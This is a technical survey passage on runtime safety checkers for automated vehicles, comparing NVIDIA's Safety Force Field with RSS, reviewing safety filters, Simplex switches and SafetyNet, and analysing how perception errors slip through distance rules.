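The safety potential, ρ, measures how much two claimed sets overlap. It is positive when they overlap and zero otherwise, though engineers can make it rise smoothly just before the sets touch. One version adds up how long each road user would keep moving after the first overlap. With the cars 20 m apart, the rear car would need another 1.6 seconds to stop, while the front car would already be stationary and add nothing. At 24 m, the total is only 0.7 seconds. The potential therefore tends to be larger when the impact would be faster.

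SFF then asks how each possible action would change the potential. In the car-following case, the distance left between the two stopping points is

*m* = *g* + *v*_f² / (2 × 8) − *v*_r² / (2 × 4)

where *g* is the gap and *v*_f and *v*_r are the speeds of the front and rear cars. It changes at the rate

d*m*/d*t* = *v*_f (1 + *a*_f / 8) − *v*_r (1 + *a*_r / 4)

where *a*_f and *a*_r are the cars' accelerations, negative when they brake. The front car affects only the first term and the rear car only the second. If the rear car keeps a steady 20 m/s, its term reduces the distance by 20 m every second. Braking at 2 m/s² halves this, and braking at 4 m/s² brings it to zero. The rear car must therefore brake at 4 m/s² or harder. The front car's term cannot be negative unless it brakes harder than 8 m/s², so it may do anything else, including accelerate.

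If both cars keep a steady speed, the two terms cancel and the distance stays the same. SFF still makes the rear car brake once the claimed sets overlap, because the front car might not keep going.

The general rule applies the same test to steering and braking together. For road users A and B, with *x*_A as A's position, direction and speed, the force field on A is

*F*_AB = −∂ρ_AB / ∂*x*_A

This points in the direction in which a change in A's state would reduce the overlap fastest. A's actual motion must satisfy

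*F*_AB · d*x*_A/d*t* ≥ min *F*_AB · *s*

where *s* ranges over all the motions in A's safety procedure. In words, A must reduce the overlap at least as much as the least helpful permitted version of its own stop would. Software can display the result as an image with steering along one axis and acceleration along the other, marking each combination as acceptable or not.

When the proposed command is unacceptable, DriveWorks by default replaces it with full braking, which is much harder than the 4 m/s² the rear car above needs. Engineers can change this default to allow more steering and less braking. In the patent application, Nistér and colleagues also describe choosing the safe action closest to the planner's original one and returning control to the planner once the claimed sets no longer overlap.

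### The no-collision theorem

The theorem says that road users who all obey this rule will not collide. Suppose A and B start with a safety potential of zero. By the chain rule of calculus, the potential changes at the rate

dρ_AB/d*t* = (∂ρ_AB/∂*x*_A) · d*x*_A/d*t* + (∂ρ_AB/∂*x*_B) · d*x*_B/d*t*

By definition, carrying out a procedure never makes its own term positive. A and B must each do at least as well as their procedures, so neither term can be positive and the potential stays at zero. A collision would put both cars in the same place at the same time, which is an overlap, so they cannot collide while the potential is zero.

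The safety procedure also satisfies the rule with respect to every other road user at once, so it is always an acceptable action, though it may be the only one for a car hemmed in on both sides. RSS has a similar property, since the limits it places on a car because of different vehicles never conflict.

The proof assumes that the claimed sets start out separate and that no set grows while its owner is stopping. It can therefore fail on ice, when the front car brakes unexpectedly hard, or when detection is late, as can the RSS proof. If another driver breaks the rule, Nistér and colleagues guarantee only that the automated car will not add to the danger.

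### Differences from RSS

RSS calculates one safe distance along the lane and another across it. SFF compares two shapes at every moment until both vehicles have stopped. This avoids the flaw that Koopman, Osyk and Weast found in the RSS formula, which compares only stopping points, but requires more computation.

NVIDIA's main argument for combining the two dimensions concerns merging into slow traffic. A driver who edges diagonally into a queue has to enter the path of the car behind before getting fully ahead of it. Nistér and his co-authors argue that a model requiring either the lengthwise or the sideways gap to be safe cannot permit this. They do not name RSS, but the description fits it. SFF can allow the manoeuvre because claimed sets are short at low speed. A car moving at 2 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs only half a metre to stop. The argument is sound in theory, but they support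 it with diagrams and do not measure how often RSS blocks such a merge.

The models also treat blame differently. RSS uses the order in which the gaps became unsafe to decide who must respond. SFF bases this on what would help now, and usually constrains both parties. If one car cuts in on another, the first must not steer any closer and the second must brake or move away. The patent application discusses fault only for crashes that have already happened, and suggests that it may lie with whoever failed to carry out the procedure, unless the other party was travelling at an unreasonable speed.

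NVIDIA leaves traffic law to a separate layer of software, so a car that stops in the middle of a junction can obey SFF while blocking other traffic. The engineers accept this because they do not want collision avoidance to depend on reading traffic lights, signs or maps correctly.

Traffic lights can still affect the checker. Both models have to assume that someone may be hidden behind a building or a parked van. In the patent application, Nistér and colleagues suggest that when the car has a green light, it need not allow for a hidden vehicle coming from a side road, because that vehicle should be stopping at a red light. If perception mistakes a red light for green, the checker may ignore a danger it would otherwise have allowed for.

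### What SFF needs from perception

NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field* documentation lists three inputs: the still and moving obstacles that the car's perception reports, the car's own motion and, optionally, the structure of the road. RSS depends more on road structure because it measures distances along and across the lane. NVIDIA makes this input optional because cars usually have fewer redundant ways to perceive paths than obstacles. However, SFF works best on fast, curved roads if it has the shape of the lane.

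To allow for measurement error, SFF uses the worst value in each confidence interval, so an obstacle that might be 30 to 32 m away counts as 30 m away. This doesn't help if the perception system misses the obstacle entirely. To handle missed obstacles and false detections, Nistér and colleagues propose running the calculation separately on the output of three or more perception systems and allowing an action if most of them permit it. Every system permits the safety procedure, so the car always has at least one allowed action. If one of three systems misses a pedestrian, the other two still restrict the car, but if fog hides her from two of them, the vote permits the car to drive on.

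The patent application also describes a simpler arrangement in which a single world model can supply the planner, the controller and the collision-avoidance layer. Because these components then share perception, SFF has the same weakness as an RSS checker that reads the planner's object list.

### Mobileye's accusation of copying

A week after NVIDIA's announcement, Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) called SFF "a close replica" of RSS. Mobileye matched the proper response in RSS to the safety procedure in SFF, the dangerous situation to the unsafe situation, and response time to reaction time. It said that all five RSS rules reappeared in SFF, and that NVIDIA had approached it in 2018 about working together on safety and then withdrawn.

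One striking similarity is the phrase "Right of way is given, not taken", which is the third RSS rule in Mobileye's list and a section heading in NVIDIA's introduction. NVIDIA presents it as an existing saying without giving a source. Other matches are weaker. For example, Mobileye equates its safe lateral distance with SFF "in higher dimensions", but SFF has no separate lateral distance. It combines the lateral and longitudinal dimensions, which is the main technical difference between the models.

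Mobileye published RSS in 2017. NVIDIA's introduction gives 2017 as the date of its own mathematical paper, but the earliest filing listed in the patent application is from February 2018, so the dates do not settle which came first. Both companies had a commercial interest in being first, and Mobileye's article mentions its intellectual property rights in RSS. Researchers at Yonsei University in South Korea later described the concepts as quite similar and the two companies' example architectures as identical in outline.

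Mobileye's more useful complaint was that NVIDIA had not properly specified the safety procedure. It found only one simple example in the SFF paper and thought that following it would make driving impractical. The no-collision theorem holds for many procedures, so it does not determine which one a developer should use or how smoothly the car will drive. The patent application, published that August, gives an explicit formula for holding direction and braking, and DriveWorks offers several alternatives. These make SFF easier to implement, but they do not show that a car using it will drive well in traffic.

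### The CARLA reimplementation

NVIDIA gave its code only to approved users, and the code ran only on the company's own vehicle operating system. The Yonsei team of Suk, Kim and colleagues therefore wrote their own version in *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator* (2022). They also changed its purpose, using the safety potential to control the car's speed all the time, because they thought a separate "panic button" would leave the car driving normally until danger was imminent and then intervene abruptly. A second controller steered along the centre of the lane.

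They also replaced the prescribed safety procedures with a neural network. The network takes the vehicles' states and a map image and predicts accelerations, which the software uses to build each claimed set. They trained it on exact vehicle data from the simulator. NVIDIA's theorem does not automatically cover this version, because nothing guarantees that a predicted claimed set contains everything a vehicle might do or that the set will not grow while the vehicle stops.

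The test took place in a small simulated town with nine crossroads and 50 other vehicles. At higher levels of aggression, those vehicles more often ignored traffic lights and changed lanes without accounting for their surroundings. Each driver made 50 runs at each level. A run lasted 5,000 time steps or until the test car was in a collision. The table gives the average number of destinations reached per run, followed by the average number of steps without an accident.

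| Aggression of other vehicles | CARLA autopilot | RSS version | SFF version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92; 1,690 | 0.30; 2,115 | 1.40; 2,495 |
| Low | 0.86; 1,506 | 0.40; 2,427 | 1.36; 2,287 |
| Intermediate | 0.78; 1,436 | 0.26; 2,173 | 1.24; 2,050 |
| High | 0.52; 1,332 | 0.44; 2,594 | 1.00; 1,886 |

The SFF version reached two to five times as many destinations as the RSS version. It also went longer without an accident when the other vehicles weren't driven aggressively, but not at any of the three levels of aggression. Suk and colleagues call their policy competitive with RSS on safety, which is fair for the non-aggressive condition but generous for the highest level of aggression.

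None of the drivers was safe in absolute terms. The best result was an average of 2,594 steps out of 5,000, which means that at most 25 of the 50 runs reached the end and at least half ended in a collision. The figures do not separate collisions by cause, so some may have been the other vehicles' fault.

The experiment compares complete driving policies. It does not measure how many of a learned policy's unsafe proposals an SFF checker would stop, and the team reports no trial with missed or falsely detected objects.

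NVIDIA's DriveWorks documentation for SFF, copyrighted 2019 and 2020, is labeled "For Test and Development only", so it is weak evidence about the cars that NVIDIA's customers are selling in 2026. The classical software stack in the new Mercedes S-Class has a similar supervising role, but that alone does not show that the stack uses SFF.

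## Simple rule-based controllers around neural planners

RSS and the Safety Force Field determine when a car is too close to something. Developers must also decide what the car does when the checker rejects the planner's proposal. Published designs choose another trajectory from a set of candidates, move the command to the nearest permitted value, or hand control to a fallback.

### What happens to a rejected proposal

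Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry 60 m ahead. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it will stop in 50 m, 10 m short of the lorry. The learned policy outputs a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s².

A checker that chooses between trajectories receives the policy's plan for the next few seconds, along with the surrounding objects, their predicted movements and a map. If the plan fails the checker's tests, the checker tests a set of alternatives, such as keeping a steady speed or stopping in the lane. The car then follows the acceptable alternative closest to the original plan. The policy submits a new plan moments later and regains control as soon as one passes.

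A safety filter receives a single command and outputs the nearest permitted one. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, give the condition that every command must meet:

d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets *h* fall quickly while it is large, but *h* must level off as it approaches zero. In the lorry example, *h* can be the margin *m*, which changes at the rate −*v*(1 + *a*/4) for a car with speed *v* and acceleration *a*. With α set to 1 per second, the condition becomes

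*a* ≤ 4(*m*/*v* − 1)

At 60 m, the limit is −2 m/s², so the filter replaces the proposed acceleration with gentle braking. At 80 m, the limit would be +2 m/s² and the filter would pass the proposal unchanged. The policy's commands take effect again whenever they are within the limit, without a formal handover.

If several objects each impose a limit, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command that satisfies them all with the least change. Sometimes no such command exists. Gadipudi and colleagues describe a robot coasting towards an obstacle when no available acceleration meets the condition. Their filter then allows a violation at a penalty, so it still produces a command but no longer guarantees safety. Other filters blend the policy's command with one from a safety controller, according to *RTAEval* (2023), a software framework for comparing these mechanisms.

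A Simplex switch either accepts the policy's command or discards it. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the switch applies Sha's test one time step ahead, checking whether the fallback could still recover the system. If the car in the example updates its command ten times a second, each step of acceleration uses about 2.5 m of its margin. The switch allows three steps, which bring the car to about 54 m from the lorry with 2.4 m of margin left. A fourth step would use slightly more than the remaining margin, so the fallback takes over and brakes at 4 m/s². With these settings, the filter intervenes earlier and more gently than the switch.

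A switch needs an explicit rule for returning control. The neural Simplex design retrains the network after a mistake and returns control once the network is unlikely to repeat it. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design with two fallbacks based on RSS, one that drives to a chosen stopping place and a stricter one that only avoids collisions. In one simulated test, another car braked unexpectedly while the automated car was accelerating towards its stopping place. The stricter fallback took over and braked. When the other car stopped braking, the first fallback resumed and completed the stop. The design returns control one layer at a time, ending with the main controller.

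Designers can also combine the methods. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of competing robots, passes safe commands unchanged and searches for a nearby safe alternative when a command is unsafe. If the search fails, a fallback policy takes over.

### SafetyNet

SafetyNet (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) is a candidate-selection system from the Level 5 self-driving division of Woven Planet, a Toyota company. Its developers tested it on public roads. Its learned policy is a neural planner that takes as input the positions, sizes, types and recent movements of nearby road users, as well as obstacles, traffic lights, a detailed map and the route.

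The team trained the planner to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. During training, they artificially shifted the car's position so the network would learn to recover from small errors. A model of the car's motion converts the network's output into a trajectory the car can physically follow.

The fallback layer tests each trajectory in three ways:

| Check | Reasons for rejection |
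|---|---|
| Physical feasibility | Acceleration, steering or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) exceeds limits found in vehicle tests |
| Traffic law | The car would run a stop sign or red light, violate another driver's right of way, or leave the drivable surface |
| Collision | The car would overlap another road user's predicted position, or leave too little distance or time |

If a trajectory fails, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane while holding a speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It applies the same checks to these and selects the passing one closest to the planner's trajectory. Vitelli and colleagues do not explain what happens if none passes.

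They tested the system in simulation on another 80 hours of recorded driving, divided into 25-second scenes. The simulated car could depart from the recorded route. Other road users could change speed to avoid it, but they stayed on their recorded paths. The table gives the number of events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
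| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +30% |

The planner had a collision about every 11 miles on its own and every 217 miles with the fallback layer. Both rates would be intolerable on a real road, though the broad definition of a collision includes coming within 5 cm of another road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road. Leaving the drivable surface was among the main reasons the layer rejected trajectories, because the planner tended to cut corners. The planner also underestimated the size of buses and other large vehicles. Simple geometry can catch both mistakes, so the layer was well suited to this planner.

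The 95 per cent figure doesn't include perception failures. Each test scene contains recorded perception output, the car's trajectory and a map. The planner, the fallback layer and the simulator's collision check therefore all used the same recorded objects. If the original perception system had missed a pedestrian, the simulated car could have driven through her without the simulator registering a collision. An object detected by mistake would have counted as a real obstacle.

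The result is good evidence that explicit rules can catch a neural planner's mistakes when the object list is correct. It also gives a rough estimate of coverage for planning errors, although it counts collisions instead of unsafe proposals. The two layers differ in one useful way. The fallback layer gets its forecasts of other road users from a separate prediction module, while the planner has to infer their future movements from their past ones.

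That extra forecast does not prevent every crash. In one simulated failure, the planner moved the car close to the centre line in steps that each passed the checks. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and no fallback trajectory left a comfortable gap. Vitelli and colleagues explain that their checks set no minimum distance from lane boundaries and do not fully allow for uncertain predictions.

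The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with human safety drivers on board. The car merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked vehicles. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time. The test shows that the combination can run on a real car in busy streets, but it was far too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, which would mean only 0.7 collisions in 150 miles. The paper gives no count of safety-driver takeovers and does not separate necessary interventions from unnecessary ones.

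Even so, SafetyNet gives more detail than other developers do about checks on learned trajectories. Waymo's description of its validation layer and NVIDIA's of its parallel stack, both covered in the opening section, explain what the checks are for but give no comparable figures for prevented collisions or time in fallback.

### Simplex designs for lane changes

Academic researchers have mostly used Simplex switches, often for lane changes on busy roads. *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Simplex-Drive, which puts a verified switch around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

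The fallback uses velocity obstacles. It rules out speeds and directions that would lead to a collision with any nearby vehicle and chooses from the rest. If a car 30 m ahead is travelling at 15 m/s, continuing straight behind it at 20 m/s would cause a crash in about six seconds, so the fallback excludes that velocity. The basic method assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity, whereas RSS allows for hard braking by the car ahead.

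Chen and colleagues formally prove the design correct and test it in a simulated case study of lane changes in dense traffic. They report that the car always remained safe and lost no control performance, even when the learned policy moved towards unsafe states. This supports the switching design for one manoeuvre in simulation, but does not show how it would perform when other drivers break the assumptions behind the fallback.

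*RTA-IR* (2023) uses RSS to decide when to switch between a learned policy and two verifiable safety controllers. The policy imitates expert drivers through adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from the experts' and the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. One of the controllers takes over when the policy proposes an unsafe action, and the policy regains control once the situation is safe under the RSS conditions. In tests of one driving task at two traffic densities, the system was safer and more efficient than the baseline method.

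*Runtime assurance of learning based lane changing control* presents a similar design and proves that its switching logic avoids collisions. In motorway simulations using SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, the design remained reasonably efficient at different traffic volumes. SUMO models vehicle movements but not cameras or lidar, so these results also concern decisions made with correct information.

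### Checks on end-to-end networks

Tests with end-to-end networks can expose perception errors because the checker often relies on objects the network itself detects. *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests such a system, FusionAssurance, in the CARLA simulator. One network turns camera and lidar data into a planned path, a map of obstacles and the state of traffic lights. A separate controller follows the path while steering away from the obstacles.

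The controller uses model predictive control, which simulates the car's motion over a short horizon and selects the inputs with the lowest total cost. The cost rises as the car departs from the network's path, changes its controls abruptly or approaches an obstacle. The controller resembles a safety filter, but it penalizes collisions heavily rather than forbidding them, so it offers no guarantee like that of a barrier function.

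The team ran 42 routes with two ways of processing lidar data. The cruder one sorts the points into a flat histogram, while PointPillars preserves more of their three-dimensional structure, which helps the network detect small objects. A higher infraction score means fewer collisions and traffic violations, and the driving score combines the infraction score with the share of the route completed.

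| Lidar processing | Controller | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | Simple rules | 93.8% | 0.865 | 81.1 |
| Histogram | Predictive, with obstacle avoidance | 97.2% | 0.857 | 83.2 |
| PointPillars | Simple rules | 97.0% | 0.840 | 81.4 |
| PointPillars | Predictive, without obstacle avoidance | 97.8% | 0.844 | 82.6 |
| PointPillars | Predictive, with obstacle avoidance | 99.97% | 0.907 | 90.7 |

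The same safety controller added 9.2 points to the driving score with PointPillars but only 2.1 with the histogram, where the infraction score got slightly worse. One would expect this if the controller can avoid only obstacles the network detects. The comparison isn't conclusive, because lidar processing also affects the planned path and Zhou and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between runs.

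Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, put a rule-based switch around TransFuser++, an end-to-end network that drives from a front camera and lidar. They tested it in CARLA on situations in which vehicles, including emergency vehicles, run a red light. Their checker adds up the risk along the network's proposed path and hands control to a predictive planner if necessary. A road user at the origin creates a risk at the point (*x*, *y*) of

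*U* = *A* exp[−½(*x*²/σ_x² + *y*²/σ_y²)]

where *x* and *y* are distances along and across the road user's heading. *A* is the peak risk, and σ_x and σ_y control how far the risk extends. A high-risk car 4.5 m long has a peak of 4 and a lengthwise spread of about 7 m, so the risk 7 m in front of its centre is 2.4. Traffic rules change these fields. For example, the automated car loses its right of way at a junction if an emergency vehicle is less than 20 m from it or should enter within ten seconds. The junction itself then becomes an area of high risk.

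The combined system had 89 per cent fewer collisions than TransFuser++ alone. But its checker used TransFuser++'s object detections, plus exact speeds, lane positions, emergency-vehicle labels and map data from the simulator, so the result is mainly evidence that explicit right-of-way rules help. A vehicle that TransFuser++ failed to detect would also be missing from the checker's risk calculation, though in CARLA, unlike in SafetyNet's simulation, the self-driving car could still crash into it.

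Language-based driving models can make mistakes that no distance rule covers. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) cites misunderstood directions and descriptions of things that are not there. A car that turns left after being told to turn right may still keep a safe distance from everyone. The paper therefore proposes a Simplex switch that tests whether the car is going in the instructed direction and still making progress.

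Collision checks also miss errors in the route. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* reports 108 simulated runs per method with a route planner that sometimes skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted the remaining travel budget. The car completed its mission in 44 per cent of runs, with or without a Simplex collision check. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish raised this to 73 per cent. Another monitor, which checked the mission rules only at the current moment, triggered the fallback about 30 times per run without improving the success rate, often because the mission could no longer be completed by then.

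### Needless braking and blocked traffic

A checker makes so many decisions that even a tiny error rate can cause trouble. If it tests ten commands a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, it will intervene needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. With 1,000 cars driving at once, that is about 36 times an hour.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that frequent emergency braking can cause rear-end crashes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m apart, and the front one brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. If the driver behind takes a second to react and then also brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits the front one at a relative speed of 8 m/s (about 29 km/h). If the front car brakes at only 4 m/s² and the driver behind responds the same way, the gap shrinks by 4 m and the cars don't collide. Full braking is therefore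 a risky default when gentler braking would satisfy the rules.

A checker need not make the ride rougher. SafetyNet's layer reduced uncomfortable braking by 92 per cent because it also rejected trajectories with abrupt changes in acceleration. But it also made the car drive more slowly. Passive events, in which the car fell behind the human driver in the recording and was at least 5 m/s slower, rose by 30 per cent. Vitelli and colleagues consider this a necessary trade-off. Their 25-second scenes were too short to show what happens when a car blocks a junction for several minutes.

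Stopping for too many possible hazards can leave a car stuck. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, TransFuser++ had the best infraction score, 0.982, but completed only 92 per cent of its routes. They attribute the incomplete routes to the planner stopping for every potential obstacle and then failing to move around it. In one of their test cases, two cars met at a T-junction after one had turned too wide and the other too tightly. Under the original planner, both stopped and waited indefinitely. The FusionAssurance controller slowed the car, took a wider turn and returned to the planned path about two seconds later.

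An intervention can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) measured this for robot arms by comparing the same tasks with and without a filter. In one set of 500 pairs of runs, the filter made 122 unsafe runs safe and 7 safe runs unsafe. The filter could test the consequences of each action in an exact simulator, which no car has on a public road.

### Switching back and forth

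Control can switch rapidly between the learned policy and the fallback controller if the policy regains it as soon as the danger passes. The fallback slows the car until the policy's proposal is acceptable again, the policy accelerates, and the fallback takes over at the next step. Each change can jolt the car and confuse drivers behind it.

Designers can prevent this by requiring a larger margin to return control to the policy than to take it away, or by keeping the fallback in charge for a minimum period. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) used a minimum period of 12.45 seconds for a mobile robot with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The switch kept the robot within 0.9 m of its path, as intended, but reduced its average speed on routes that required the fallback. At 20 m/s, a car with the same minimum period would travel about 250 m before its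 policy could resume control. The study suggests limiting the average frequency of switching instead, which would give the policy more time in control but require stricter monitoring of each return.

### Policies that come to depend on the checker

Some developers train the policy with the checker already in place, to prevent crashes during the trial and error of reinforcement learning. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that the policy may then perform poorly without the checker. Gadipudi and colleagues measured a severe case in simulated robots moving among obstacles and one another. They took a policy trained with a checker by a standard reinforcement learning method, and when they removed the checker, the robots collided in 98 per cent of episodes.

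They give two reasons. The filter converts many different unsafe commands into the same safe one, so during training the policy receives the same reward whether its command was slightly unsafe or reckless. The filter also keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the policy gets no experience escaping from them.

Their remedy trains the policy only on the commands that the robots actually carried out and on artificial near-collision states labelled with the filter's outputs. Policies that used only local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered episodes with several robots or fixed obstacles. Policies that observed the whole scene still collided in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes in the hardest setting, which had three robots and four obstacles.

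Dependence on the filter may be acceptable if the filter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The proof requires a filter that prevents every violation and restricts the policy no more than necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* also keeps its filter on, and trains the policy to avoid commands that would trigger needless corrections.

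A driving checker that can miss objects does not meet the first of those requirements. Suppose a policy trained alone makes an unsafe proposal in one of every 1,000 hazardous encounters, and its checker independently misses one in 1,000, so both fail in one encounter in a million. If training beside the checker makes the policy unsafe in one encounter in ten, both fail in one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often, even though their failures are still independent.

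SafetyNet's planner avoided this problem during training because it learned from human driving without the fallback layer. Its engineers could still come to depend on the layer. With the layer in place, collisions stayed near zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of data, and Vitelli and colleagues conclude that such immature planners can be safely deployed to speed up development. Their evidence comes from a simulation in which the recorded objects were always correct. On the road, an immature planner would make the car more dependent on a checker that uses the same perception output as the planner.

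## How perception errors pass through the checker

A perception error is dangerous when it makes a distance rule permit more acceleration than the real situation allows. The opposite error makes the car slow down or stop unnecessarily. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide sensing errors into misses, ghosts, inaccurate measurements of position or speed, and mistakes about meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light. A late detection is a miss that ends when the car is already too close.

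The table applies some of these errors to the car from the earlier examples, travelling at 20 m/s with the same RSS settings. Once the rule takes effect, the car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², the minimum RSS requires.

| Error | Real gap when the rule takes effect | Gap the rule should require | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead at 20 m/s, reported 4 m too far away | 39.2 m | 43.2 m | No collision, even if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² |
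| Stopped car reported as moving at 20 m/s | 43.2 m | 68.2 m | Collision at 11.6 m/s |
| Stopped car first reported at 40 m | 40 m | 68.2 m | Collision at 12.6 m/s |
| Stopped car never reported | The rule never takes effect | 68.2 m | Collision at 20 m/s unless the policy brakes |
| Stopped car reported on an empty road | No real object | None | Needless stop |

### Small errors and the room to absorb them

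The first error, of 4 m, is harmless because the following car holds a steady speed during its response time, while RSS allows for acceleration. This leaves 8.2 m to spare, about twice the error. That margin would also cover an overestimate of the front car's speed by up to 3.6 m/s. But if the following car had been accelerating and the front car had braked at 8 m/s², the 4 m error would have led to a collision at 5.7 m/s. The basic formula has no separate allowance for measurement error.

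Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect a car that drives comfortably to stay well clear of the unsafe distance, so that reasonable measurement errors rarely make a dangerous situation look safe. This is true when the policy is working well, but a checker matters most when the policy has driven right up to the limit, leaving no margin for measurement error.

An error in the position of a vehicle ahead is dangerous when it places the vehicle too far away. Scores on common object-detection benchmarks depend little on the direction of an error. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives the example of a predicted box that does not cover the side of an obstacle facing the car, an error that standard scores may not distinguish from many less serious ones.

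### A stopped car reported as moving

The front car is stationary, but the checker has the wrong speed for it, so the RSS formula subtracts 25 m for the distance that car would cover while braking. The checker therefore requires a gap of only 43.2 m, when the true safe distance is 68.2 m. The following car drives the 25 m between those two distances at full speed, which takes 1.25 seconds, and the checker approves every command.

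Half a second after the rule takes effect, the car is 33.2 m from the stationary car. If it brakes at 4 m/s² over that distance, it is still moving at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 33.2), or about 11.6 m/s (42 km/h), when it hits. Braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it 8.2 m short, so a checker that responds with full braking would prevent this collision. But full braking is more dangerous when the detected object does not exist and another car is close behind, so no single braking force suits both errors.

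Perception software has a good chance of correcting a wrong speed. If both cars were travelling at 20 m/s, the gap would stay the same, but here it shrinks by 2 m every tenth of a second. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame can detect this contradiction, but the distance formula can't because it uses only the current values.

### Late and intermittent detection

At 20 m/s, each tenth of a second of delay takes 2 m from the distance available for stopping. If perception first detects a stopped car at 40 m, the approaching car has 30 m left after its response time and must brake at 6.7 m/s², which is possible on a dry road but may not be on a wet one.

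Detection can get worse as the car gets closer to an object. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested perception in the CARLA simulator with a parked ambulance partly blocking the view. In rain at night, confidence in the hidden object rose and then dropped as the car approached. The study judged this unsafe because detection was too late and too unstable for the car to react within the necessary margin.

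Tracking software keeps an object in its output for a few frames after the detector loses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. A checker that reads the tracker's output has correct information about the vehicle during the first nine misses and none during the last five.

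A safety controller can brake too late if perception briefly loses the vehicle ahead. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined deliberate interference that made the vehicle ahead vanish from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 12 m, and 27.3 per cent of the simulated motorway runs ended in a collision. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less common, but the gap fell below 1 m in 34.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.3 per cent without interference.

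### Missed objects and hidden ones

The RSS rule on limited visibility requires the car to drive as if any hidden position may contain a road user moving at any reasonable speed. The rule works only if perception marks the position as hidden. When a detector misses a pedestrian standing in full view, the perception output marks her position as empty road, so the rule has neither an object nor a hidden area to respond to.

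### Ghosts and wrong classes

A checker treats a falsely detected object, or ghost, like a real one. If the policy reads the same object list as the checker, it will probably brake for the ghost anyway, and the checker changes little. An end-to-end policy works from the raw sensor data and may correctly ignore the ghost, in which case the checker overrides a good decision.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores errors by the braking, steering or loss of speed they would cause. In one recorded scene, the detector reported a nonexistent object for 24 frames. Responding to it would have required only 1.46 m/s² of braking at any moment, but over the full 24 frames it would have slowed the car by 17.5 m/s, almost enough to stop a car travelling at 20 m/s. In the same scene, the detector missed a vehicle ahead in the lane for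 38 frames. Avoiding that vehicle by braking alone would have taken at least 10 m/s², the maximum on the study's scale, but a lane change with about 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration would have been enough. A checker that can only brake could not make that lane change, even after the detector found the vehicle.

Distance rules use an object's class mainly to choose the numbers in the formula and determine who has priority. For a pedestrian standing in a residential street, with a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², RSS allows for up to 50 cm of movement, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. If perception classifies her as a post, the checker no longer requires that margin. Half a metre will seldom determine whether the car hits her, but mistaking a moving vehicle for a fixed obstacle, or the reverse, changes the safe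 distance by 25 m in the 20 m/s example.

Classes also matter because some collisions do more harm than others. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes how Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo measured this. They compare the worst harm that could result from the action the car would choose with its own perception and from the action it would choose with a reference system. Their case study dealt with uncertainty about the class of road users.

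### The "probably approximately correct" test

No sensor measures everything exactly, so engineers need a way to tell which errors they can accept. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge an error by its effect on the car's decision. They write *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the quality of action *a* in the true state *s*, and *ŝ* for the state that perception reports. The policy π picks the action with the highest quality in the state it receives. Perception is good enough at that moment if

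*Q*(*s*, π(*ŝ*)) ≥ *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − ε

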